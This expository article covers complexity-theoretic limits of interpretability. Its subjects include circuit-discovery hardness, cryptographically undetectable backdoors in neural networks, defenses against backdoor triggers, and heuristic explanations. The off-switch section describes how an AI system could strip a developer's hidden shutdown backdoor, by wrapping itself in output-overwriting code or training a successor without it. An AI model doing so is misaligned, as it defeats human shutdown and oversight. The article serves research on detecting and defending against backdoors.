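# What can be learned from a neural network's weights: complexity-theoretic limits of interpretability

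## What did Aaronson ask, and which questions about weights are provably hard?

A neural network is a function defined completely by its architecture, which specifies how its units connect, and its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has both can run the network on any input and read every intermediate value, but may still be unable to predict what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that addresses this problem by looking inside networks, and mechanistic interpretability is the part of it that tries to break the computation into pieces a person can follow. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, bears on how far this work can go, because the weights can determine a fact that no efficient algorithm can extract from them.

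Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing at the University of Texas at Austin, came to the subject during a leave at OpenAI. *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, from November 2022, covers eight approaches to alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), including off switches, sandboxes and debates between AIs. Interpretability is the third, and Aaronson thought it perhaps the most popular. He argued that a brain scanner gives a crude snapshot, whereas "we can see exactly what every neuron in a neural net is doing". His example was an experiment by Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt. A language model that has seen a run of wrong answers in its prompt will go on producing wrong answers, but they found a representation of the right answer in the inner layers, which the output layer then overrode. Aaronson added that nobody knew a principled reason why this had to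 work.

Later in the lecture, while discussing his own projects, he described a theorem by Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two co-authors about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only on special inputs. No efficient test can find these backdoors, even with access to every weight. He said some people had treated the theorem as "kind of a lemon" for interpretability, and he proposed using it as an off switch. The theorem is in tension with the earlier part of the lecture, where he celebrated being able to see every neuron, because that access does not reveal the backdoors.

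Three years later, Aaronson asked the question that connects them. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk to the UK AI Safety Institute's alignment workshop on 29 October 2025, he asked what one can learn from the weights of a deep network in polynomial time, beyond what one could learn from black-box access. Black-box access means choosing inputs and seeing only the outputs. White-box access means having the full architecture and all the weights. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³, which is what theorists usually mean by "efficient".

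The question needs a time limit because someone with unlimited time could learn everything about a network's behaviour by running it on every possible input, without seeing the weights. But a network that reads 300 bits has more possible inputs than the observable universe has atoms. The question also needs the comparison with black-box access because ordinary testing already answers some questions quickly. For example, one can estimate how often a network outputs 1 on random inputs by sampling. There is no settled theory for the other questions. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, describes teaching a course on alignment theory in a field with no core of nontrivial theorems that its members regard as canonical.

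### A formula written into weights

Some questions are hard no matter how readable the weights are. Aaronson's example is deciding whether any input makes a given network output 1. A small construction shows why this is hard.

A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses over variables that can each be 0 or 1. Each clause joins three terms with "or", as in (x1 or not-x2 or x3). An assignment of values satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true, and 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a satisfying assignment exists. The problem belongs to NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly. For 3SAT, the proof is a satisfying assignment. 3SAT is also NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

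A network whose units apply ReLU(z) = max(0, z) can compute the formula. The clause above fails only when x1 = 0, x2 = 1, and x3 = 0. Then x2 − x1 − x3 equals 1, and in the other seven cases it is zero or negative, so ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3) is 1 when the clause fails and 0 otherwise. One hidden unit is enough for any clause. It adds the variables that carry a "not", subtracts those that don't, then subtracts one less than the number of "nots" (which adds 1 if there are none), and applies ReLU to the result. The sum S of the hidden units counts the failed clauses, and the output unit computes ReLU(1 − S), which is 1 if no clause fails and 0 if any does.

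So the network outputs 1 exactly on the inputs that satisfy the formula. Every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and a reader can copy the formula straight back out of them. An algorithm that answered Aaronson's question for every such network in polynomial time would solve 3SAT. (The restriction to 0/1 inputs is doing some work. If inputs may take any value in between, setting them all to 1/2 makes the output 1 whatever the formula. Subtracting min(x, 1 − x) for each variable inside the output unit, at a cost of two more hidden units per variable, repairs this.)

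"Provably hard" therefore means hard unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm. Almost nobody expects that, but nobody has ruled it out, and Aaronson noted that the 372 results OpenAI released in October 2026 did not include P ≠ NP. Later that month, an OpenAI model refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables n. The model's algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, which shrinks the exponent only by a slowly growing factor and leaves the running time far above any polynomial. NP-hardness results still hold, but "NP-hard" can no longer be explained as "needs exponential time".

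The weights can still be useful. Suppose each clause contains a single term, as in "x1 and not-x2 and x3" and so on through all n variables. The network then outputs 1 on exactly one input. Someone with black-box access has to guess that input, which takes about half of the 2ⁿ possibilities on average. Someone with the weights can read it off their signs. The same architecture therefore includes some networks where white-box access gives an enormous advantage and, at least if P ≠ NP, others where it gives no efficient answer.

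For safety, we usually want to know instead that no input produces the bad output. Such claims belong to coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short, checkable proofs. A single bad input refutes the claim, but a true claim may have no short proof. Paul Christiano's no-coincidence conjecture concerns when a true claim must have one.

Aaronson also expects that, in the worst case, cryptography can hide some information about a network's behaviour. The tool would be obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its text reveals as little as possible about how. Obfuscation applies to networks because a network can simulate any Boolean circuit, which is a fixed arrangement of logic gates. On bits, ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "and", and 1 − x computes "not". Translating an obfuscated circuit into a network gate by gate therefore produces weights that are just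 as opaque.

He also passed on a question from Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center about whether the weights are the right thing to examine. Some properties of a trained network depend only on its weights but may be easy to compute only with the record of its training. Neyman asked whether there is always a digest of that record, about as short as the weights, that would work as well. Aaronson's candidate counterexample comes from RSA encryption. Let the training record be a very long number x, and let the "trained model" be bˣ mod N, where N is the product of two large primes, p and q. Given x, it is easy to compute cˣ mod N for another base c. The remainder of x on division by (p − 1)(q − 1) is a short digest that would work as well, but nobody knows how to compute it, or any other such digest, without factoring N.

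### Searching for subcircuits

Interpretability researchers more often look for a small part of a network that accounts for one behaviour than ask whether the network can ever output 1. They call this part a circuit, but "subcircuit" avoids confusion with Boolean circuits. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) is the most systematic study of how hard it is to find one. It covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the most basic networks, which alternate weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function, and treats each neuron as a unit that a subcircuit may include or leave out.

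Most of their queries have a local version, which covers one input or a finite set of known inputs, and a global version, which covers every possible input.

| Query | What the solver must find or decide | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient subcircuit | At most u neurons that reproduce the network's output on their own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation | At most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
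| Clamping | At most u neurons that change the output when fixed at a given value | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching | At most k neurons that carry over the output of input y when they receive their activations from y | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary subcircuit | At most k neurons that overlap with every sufficient subcircuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness | Whether the output survives every removal of at most k neurons from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
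| Quasi-minimal sufficient subcircuit | A sufficient subcircuit and one neuron it cannot lose | Polynomial time | Open |
| Gnostic neurons | Neurons that are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another | Polynomial time | Open |

An NP-complete problem is NP-hard and also lies in NP, so one can translate it into satisfiability and use solvers that often do well in practice. The global search for a sufficient subcircuit is harder. In the local version, checking a candidate takes one run of the network and one of the subcircuit. In the global version, one must check that the two agree on every input, which is a coNP-type task. The search therefore has the form "some subcircuit exists such that for all inputs", which the class Σ₂ᵖ captures. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap between the local and global versions partly explains what other researchers call interpretability illusions,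 where a subcircuit matches the network on a test set but not elsewhere.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time that may grow explosively with k but grows only polynomially with everything else. Under a standard assumption much like P ≠ NP, finding sufficient subcircuits is not fixed-parameter tractable in the network's depth, the numbers of input and output neurons, the largest weight and bias, or the size of the subcircuit. The difficulty is therefore not limited to deep networks or large subcircuits. A network of a million neurons has about 10⁵³ possible sets of ten, and the theorem rules out any general method that avoids this kind of growth. Robustness is an exception, because if the set of neurons under suspicion is small, one can test all its subsets on a known input. The global version also needs the number of input neurons to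 be small.

The hard queries are also hard to approximate. For finding the smallest sufficient subcircuit, and likewise for ablation, clamping, patching and necessary subcircuits, Adolfi and colleagues rule out algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer and schemes that get within any chosen percentage of it. They also rule out three kinds of probabilistic algorithm, including fast ones that err in only a small number of cases. These standards are strict. Guaranteeing an answer at most three times too large is a weaker requirement than getting arbitrarily close, and an algorithm that fails on a small fraction of networks may still fail on a great many.

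Finding a quasi-minimal subcircuit is still tractable. This is weaker than finding a minimal one, in which every neuron is indispensable, because the searcher identifies only one neuron whose removal breaks the behaviour, and others may be unnecessary. The search puts the neurons in any order and removes them from the front. The behaviour is intact with none removed and gone with all removed, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks it. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a network of a million neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular methods succeed at roughly this task. Their example is the automated procedure of Conmy and colleagues (2023), which goes through components one at a time and deletes those whose removal has little effect on behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard queries, which is how Adolfi and colleagues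 explain its mixed record on faithfulness and size.

All these hardness results concern the worst case, meaning that no efficient algorithm works on every network, including contrived ones. Average-case hardness would be a claim about networks drawn at random from some distribution, and hardness for trained networks would be a different claim from either. The proofs take a problem already known to be hard and encode it in a network, much as the clauses above became hidden units. Training on photographs or text does not build networks that way, so the theorems do not establish whether the networks people use are hard to search.

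Adolfi and colleagues anticipate this reply. They defend worst-case analysis as the right starting point while so little is known about the structure of real networks. They grant that trained networks could have some structure, such as redundancy, that makes the search easy, but they judge that the evidence so far is against this because existing heuristics give inconsistent and often unfaithful results. This seems too quick, because the poor results could be due to bad heuristics rather than to trained networks being hard instances.

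A related problem is hard in general but can be tractable when the system has the right structure. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, proves that deciding whether one input variable can be removed from a system without changing any of its decisions is coNP-complete when a Boolean circuit defines the system, even if there are only two possible actions. Yet he carried out the full check for a decision tree that classifies digits from sixteen image blocks with four possible values each, about 4.3 billion combinations. Each leaf of the tree gives a single prediction for a box of combinations, so he could compare boxes instead of checking every combination. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every prediction on 510 held-out inputs, but preserving every prediction over all combinations took fifteen. Decision trees are much easier to analyse than neural networks, and nobody has found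 an equivalent of these boxes for large trained networks.

### Guarantees for particular networks

Another response to worst-case hardness is to try to prove something about a particular trained network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for subcircuits using neural network verifiers, programs that prove bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. They gave the network and a candidate subcircuit the same input, and used the verifier to check whether any input within a small distance of a chosen example makes their outputs differ by more than a tolerance δ. This is the same type of question as "does any input make it output 1?", so it is hard in the worst case, but the verifier could answer it for small vision models.

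Their search deletes components one at a time and keeps a deletion only if the proof still succeeds. They compared it with the same search using sampled inputs instead of proofs, on models for small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images (TaxiNet). They measured size in neurons for MNIST and in convolutional filters for the others.

| Dataset | Time, sampling (s) | Time, proof (s) | Size, sampling | Size, proof | Sampled subcircuits that stay within δ on the whole region |
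|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 2,971 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| MNIST | 0.31 | 612 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.11 | 991 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 180 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

Every subcircuit found with proofs stays within the tolerance by construction. The method with proofs takes thousands of times longer to run, and its subcircuits are only slightly larger. The last column is arguably more important, since it shows how often a subcircuit that passed its tests fails on inputs very close to the ones tested. Hadad and colleagues also certified subcircuits against changes in the values that stand in for the rest of the network, which took up to an hour and a half per subcircuit on CIFAR-10. Their guarantees cover infinitely many inputs, but only those near the chosen examples, so they fall between the local and global queries of Adolfi and colleagues.

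Hadad and colleagues use a toy network to show that a subcircuit can contain a smaller faithful one even when no single unit can be deleted from it. The network's six units compute x2, x1, x1, x1⊕x2, x1⊕x2 and 0, where ⊕ is exclusive or, and the network combines all six with ⊕, so its output is x2. The first three units alone also give x2, but deleting any one of them changes the output, so a search that deletes one unit at a time stops there. Deleting the second and third together would leave the first unit, which computes x2 by itself. Hadad and colleagues prove that the one-at-a-time search avoids this problem whenever adding components to a faithful subcircuit can never make it unfaithful, and they give conditions on the certified regions that ensure this. Even then, the search may miss the smallest faithful subcircuit. To find that, they use a slower method that requires solving another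 NP-complete problem, which modern solvers can often do.

The method works only on networks that its verifiers can handle. Verifiers can now handle some networks with millions of parameters, but transformers, the architecture behind large language models, remain a major challenge.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) handled larger models by certifying a different property. Swapping a few of the examples given to a discovery method can considerably change the subcircuit it returns. Anani and colleagues therefore run the method a thousand times, each time deleting examples at random, and keep the components that nearly every run selects. They can then guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that those components would stay in the circuit after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset. Because the runs share most of their computation, the whole procedure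 takes only about 2.4 times as much computation as a single run. They applied it to the image models ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16 and to GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Their default settings for images guarantee stability against only one edit (r = 1), but with larger datasets they reached r = 59.

On three language tasks, the certified subcircuits of GPT-2 Small matched the accuracy of the uncertified ones with 38% to 75% fewer connections. But the certificate covers only the stability of the search, not the subcircuit's faithfulness to the network. A discovery method that ignored its data and always returned the same arbitrary neurons would pass perfectly. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the certified subcircuits of ResNet-101 reach 94% accuracy, compared with 7% for the full network. This comparison also needs care, because Anani and colleagues score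 each subcircuit only on images of its own class. A subcircuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile class. Adolfi and colleagues also require a sufficient subcircuit to reproduce the network's output, including its mistakes, so by their definition a subcircuit that corrects the network this often is not sufficient for its behaviour.

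## Can a backdoor be hidden from someone who reads every weight?

The networks in the NP-hardness proofs are contrived, and ordinary training may never produce anything like them, but a dishonest trainer can contrive a network on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back, but ruling out a backdoor is much harder. Some tiny change to an application, say in the last digits of the amount requested, might always get the loan approved, and the company might be selling this change to applicants.

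The dishonest trainer produces a classifier together with a secret key, and anyone who holds the key can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives it a different label. They call the backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish the dishonest trainer's classifiers from those produced by an honest training algorithm. The theorems differ in whether the test has black-box or white-box access to the classifier.

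### Networks with one hidden layer

The black-box theorem applies to every classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. These are enough to build digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest, and changes its answer if it is. Someone without the key can't forge a signature, so they can't efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, even by reading the weights. Seeing some of the signed inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help them make new ones, a property called non-replicability. But they may well notice that the network contains a signature checker, so this method doesn't necessarily hide the backdoor itself.

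To hide the backdoor as well, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues used a method called random Fourier features, which trains a network with one hidden layer. The trainer draws the hidden layer's incoming weights from a normal distribution, applies a cosine at each hidden unit and trains only the output layer. The dishonest trainer instead draws weights that look normal but have a periodic pattern along a secret direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction flips the sign of every hidden unit's output, which flips the classification. Telling the patterned weights from normally distributed ones is a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). It is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A working detector would therefore solve a lattice problem that cryptographers assume is hard. Post-quantum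 encryption relies on the same family of problems.

The detector fails even if it also sees the training data. The trainer departs from the prescribed algorithm only in how it draws random numbers, so a client who demanded proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data would still be exposed unless the proof also covered the randomness. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, assuming that it is hard to find a large group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random graph (the planted clique problem).

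Both white-box results concern the average case, not just the worst case, but they cover only networks whose first layer is random. People usually train every layer by gradient descent, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether these backdoors would survive such training.

The CLWE construction also has a flaw, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn found, according to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not compare what a key-holder and an outsider can do. An efficient outsider can find stronger adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead the network) than the key provides. This does not refute the proof that nobody can detect the tampering. But if tampered and honest networks are indistinguishable, the outsider's method must also work on honest networks, since otherwise its success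 would reveal the tampering. The key therefore adds little to a weakness that honest networks already have. Aaronson mentioned technical issues with the 2022 results in his 2025 talk, and thought the situation needed further work.

### Deeper networks

In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson called it an open problem whether someone could plant such backdoors in deep networks, though he found it plausible. One approach uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites circuits so that, if two circuits of equal size compute the same function, no efficient test can tell which one a rewritten version came from. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) assume that such obfuscation is possible and that one-way functions exist. They prove that if companies train networks by any method and then obfuscate them, a dishonest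 company can plant a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use, and that even the honest models in this setting must contain obfuscated circuits. The theorem therefore doesn't cover networks that come straight out of training.

Bogdanov and colleagues give a partial answer for networks that nobody has obfuscated. Their theorem applies to deep feedforward networks that meet three constraints:

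- The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix that compresses n numbers into m. Its entries come from a normal distribution and stay fixed during training.
- The remaining layers, taken together, are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by bounded factors. The distortion is the ratio of the largest factor to the smallest.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values.

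These adversarial examples are the reverse of the usual kind, because a large change to the input causes an unusually small change in the output. The trainer makes this change by adding a secret vector z of +1s and −1s to any input x. Bogdanov and colleagues measure the strength of the backdoor by taking the smallest gap between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve with any pair of inputs, and dividing it by the largest gap between the outputs for x and x + z. A strength above 1 means that the trainer can always produce a smaller gap than the outsider can.

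They prove that the tampered and honest models differ by a statistical distance of about √(m/n), and that the strength is at least about 2^(n/m)/√(nm), divided by the distortion. With n = 1,000,000 and m = 10,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the distance is about 0.1 and the strength is about 10²⁵ before dividing by the distortion. At that distance, an examiner who starts with even odds that a model is honest could judge correctly at most about 55% of the time, using any test and unlimited computing time.

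The proof relies on counting. There are 2ⁿ vectors of +1s and −1s, and a matrix that compresses this much sends many of them very close to zero. An honest first layer therefore has such vectors too, but finding one is as hard as the lattice problems. The dishonest trainer avoids the search by choosing the vector and the matrix together. This slightly favours matrices that have more of these vectors than usual, but the number varies so little from matrix to matrix that the distribution barely changes. Reading the weights therefore gives almost no evidence of a backdoor, because the honest model has the same kind of weakness and the dishonest trainer differs only in knowing where it is.

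Tampering still leaves a small trace. The squares of an untampered matrix's entries add up to about nm, and those of a tampered matrix add up to about m less. In the example above, this difference is about 7% of the sum's standard deviation. Checking the sum comes within a logarithmic factor of the best that any test can do.

The theorem's guarantee for a deep network depends heavily on the distortion. Leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that satisfies the second constraint, commonly shrinks negative values to a hundredth of their size, so each layer can multiply the distortion by 100. Twelve layers would use up nearly all of the 10²⁵. Stronger compression in the first layer makes up for this, but the theorem doesn't allow later layers to compress at all, which excludes an ordinary classifier that narrows to ten outputs.

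Bogdanov and colleagues trained a demonstration network that turns pictures of clothes into vectors, which a simple classifier could label with about 89% accuracy. They could make the network's outputs for an image and its backdoored version orders of magnitude closer together than its outputs for different images of the same class. But this network compresses only 784 numbers to 256, so √(m/n) is about 0.57 and the strength formula gives less than 1. The theorem guarantees very little at that size, and they left the actual statistical distance for future work.

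This backdoor also gives the trainer less control than the one Aaronson described, in which a secret input makes the network output whatever the trainer likes. The vector z makes the network treat two inputs alike, but it doesn't let the trainer choose the output. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether stronger kinds of control are possible.

The two white-box constructions use the lattice assumption for different purposes. The CLWE construction relies on it to prevent detection, so an efficient lattice algorithm could expose the tampering. In the 2026 construction, the models would remain statistically close even if such an algorithm existed, but outsiders might be able to use it to find the collisions.

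### What a defender can still do

These theorems are all about detecting whether a model has a backdoor. A defender might instead try to recognise a trigger when it arrives, reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, or remove the backdoor without detecting it.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models backdoor detection as a game. An attacker picks a function from some class, then receives a randomly chosen trigger. The attacker must find another function in the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The defender, who has white-box access, sees either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must say which. The random trigger is essential, because an attacker who could choose both functions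 after seeing the trigger could make the two cases look identical.

With unlimited computing time, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender relearns the function many times, each time from a small random sample of the model's answers. Most samples miss the few inputs whose answers the attacker changed, so a majority vote of the relearned functions usually gives the original answer on the suspect input. If the vote disagrees with the model, the input is probably a trigger. A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to recognise, but for a class with a VC dimension of a billion, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion for this defence to work.

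This strategy takes exponential time in general, but it becomes efficient for any class of functions that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn from examples. Assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. Their attacker starts with an obfuscated function whose outputs look like coin flips, and reverses its output on the trigger. The defender can't tell a reversed coin flip from a genuine one, and the obfuscation hides that the code treats one input separately. Neural networks can simulate these circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient method recognises triggers in every network.

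Some defences inspect how the model computes its output instead of relearning the function. In a decision tree, a random string of bits reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve a deep leaf. A tree of moderate size seldom sends ordinary inputs to deep leaves, so the defender can run the tree once on the suspect input and check how deep it goes. The analogous defence for Boolean formulas looks for gates that receive unusual combinations of values, but it can fail. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that differs from a simple one on a single input, even though each gate in the backdoored formula receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time.

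Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well only when it sees signs that it is in training. They point out that nobody picks the trigger at random in deceptive alignment, so their positive results may not carry over. However, the developers have the whole training record. In the obfuscated construction, a defender who had the attacker's original key could easily find the trigger. This is an example of the gap Neyman asked about between what can be learned from the weights and what can be learned from the record of how they were made.

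A defender can reconstruct the trigger rule more easily if the attacker can act only through training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who mark certain training inputs as triggers by pairing them with a bad response. If the rule enters training only through these labels, the training procedure is an algorithm for learning the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that is triggered by the same kind of input. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn.

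Kaneko tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Two of the rules applied to lists of 16 integers from 0 to 1023. A list satisfied the first rule if the integer at a secret position was at least 512. It satisfied the second if the sum of all 16 integers, each multiplied by a secret weight, was at least 512 modulo 1024. The remaining rules came from published attacks. The table shows how well the attacker's model and the defender's model separated new triggers from other inputs when the attacker used 10,000 triggers. A score of 0.5 is chance.

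| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Secret weights on all positions | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Word statistics (BITE) | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The attackers' models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on their own training examples for the rule with secret weights, so they had memorised the labels without learning the rule. Secrecy alone did not protect a rule, since the single position was secret too.

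However, the defender must already have labelled examples that include triggers, and finding those may be the hardest part. Kaneko also tried collecting them with an existing search method, for rules that required several strings to appear together. With one or two strings, this worked about as well as using true labels. Three to eight strings required more examples, and with ten, most runs did not succeed within 10,000 examples. The theorem also does not cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the randomness of training, as in the cryptographic constructions above. It is reassuring about someone who adds bad examples to a dataset, but much less so about a company that trains the whole model.

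*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) removes backdoors without trying to detect them. It builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for addition and subtraction modulo n is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, one can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results. The chance that at least one of these three steps goes wrong is less than half, so repeating the procedure with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes errors rare.

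They apply the same idea when the true labels are close to a linear function. To label an input, the defender queries the model at two random points on a line through the input, extrapolates, and takes the median over several tries. Each point on its own is uniformly random, so an attacker gains little by corrupting the model's answers around one chosen input. By contrast, the earlier defence from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input, so it fails if the attacker has corrupted the whole neighbourhood. The number of queries in the new defence doesn't grow with the number of input variables, n, but the error does. For the new labels to be accurate to within δ, the model must be accurate to within δ/20n on most inputs.

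For functions with a few large Fourier coefficients, which include shallow decision trees, a defender can produce an entire clean model. Any sufficiently accurate model must share those large coefficients with the true function, whatever else the attacker did to the model. The defender uses the suspect model to find which coefficients are large, then estimates their values from fresh data.

The defender doesn't need the weights for any of this. The security assumption is about the true labels, not the model, and the defender can check the model's overall accuracy by sampling. But linear functions and shallow trees are far simpler than what people train large networks to compute. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

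### A hidden backdoor as an off switch

In 2022, Aaronson proposed that developers plant a backdoor in their own AI system, so that an input known only to humans would shut it down or put it under their control. Even if the system suspected a backdoor and could edit its own weights, it couldn't tell what to delete. It could rebuild itself from scratch, but might then lose other behaviours that it was trying to keep and couldn't recreate.

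By 2025 he had seen a more basic problem, that an undetectable backdoor may still be removable. A system could wrap itself in code that checks its output and overwrites anything that looks like a shutdown. It could also train a second system with the same goals and no hidden command. The oblivious defences, which remove an attacker's backdoor without finding it, would remove a developer's just as well, at least for the simple functions they cover.

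Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can rewrite a network, at roughly the same size and with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes its weights, whatever the loss function. This helps the proposal a little, because it would protect a hidden command against further training, though not against a wrapper around the model or a successor model. Aaronson left open how to define an unremovable backdoor, or one that a model could remove only by giving up useful capabilities.

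## Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation that can be checked?

A planted backdoor is hard to find because somebody hid it. An ordinary trained network may also have a consistent behaviour that nobody can explain, such as never giving a certain output, even though nobody hid anything in it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, bases its research on the belief that such behaviour always has an explanation that a computer could check, even if no person could follow it. The obvious kind of explanation would be a mathematical proof. ARC funded an attempt to write such proofs, and it uses the results to argue for a weaker kind of explanation.

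### What a proof costs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy. Each model has a single attention layer, which sets how much weight each number in the input gets. Gross and colleagues found that this layer gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copies the most heavily weighted number to the output.

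They turned this account into 102 strategies for proving that a model's accuracy is at least a given value. The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. The "cubic" proof relies on the fact that, in this architecture, a model that is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three distinct numbers each, is also right on the full sequence. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. The "sub-cubic" proofs avoid going through triples of numbers by treating all sufficiently small numbers as a group and assuming the worst case for that group. Some also replace parts of the model with simple approximations and bound the error.

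| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with two parts of the model approximated | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same approximations, with a cruder error bound | 2²² | 0.0003% |

Brute force takes about four million times as much computation as the cubic proof, whose bound is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting computation by another factor of sixteen lowers the bound by another 25 points. The sub-cubic proofs all take similar amounts of computation at this size, and their bounds depend almost entirely on how well they handle the parts they simplify. Some of these proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number receiving it. They gave tighter bounds for the same amount of computation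 in models where this assumption was more accurate, although the correlation was loose. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity.

Approximation errors are the main obstacle to shorter proofs. The table of attention weights is a product of several matrices, and a simple approximation to the whole product is very accurate. Approximating each matrix separately would take less computation, but the proof must then assume that the small errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless. In the real models the errors don't combine this way, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable explanation for this. These models have one layer, and errors have many more chances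 to compound in a deep network.

### Assuming no structure until someone finds some

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that it is hard to prove that structure is absent. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, though hardly anyone doubts it. ARC therefore looks for heuristic explanations, which give a best guess by assuming that quantities are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation. The best guess for the share of zeros in π is 1/10. Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation for the models that find the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them, and the resulting estimates are much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

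Structure that nobody had noticed can overturn a heuristic estimate, but not a proved bound. For example, the estimate can be wrong because the network contains a backdoor that nobody has pointed out. ARC hopes to make its estimates robust by searching thoroughly for structure. To account for any backdoors, it expects to have to build the explanation while the network trains.

ARC also proposes a measure of how good an explanation is, called surprise accounting. It is the number of bits needed to state the explanation plus the bits of surprise that remain once the explanation is given. ARC's example is a Boolean circuit with eight inputs that always outputs "true". The top and bottom halves of the circuit take the same inputs, and a final "or" gate combines their outputs.

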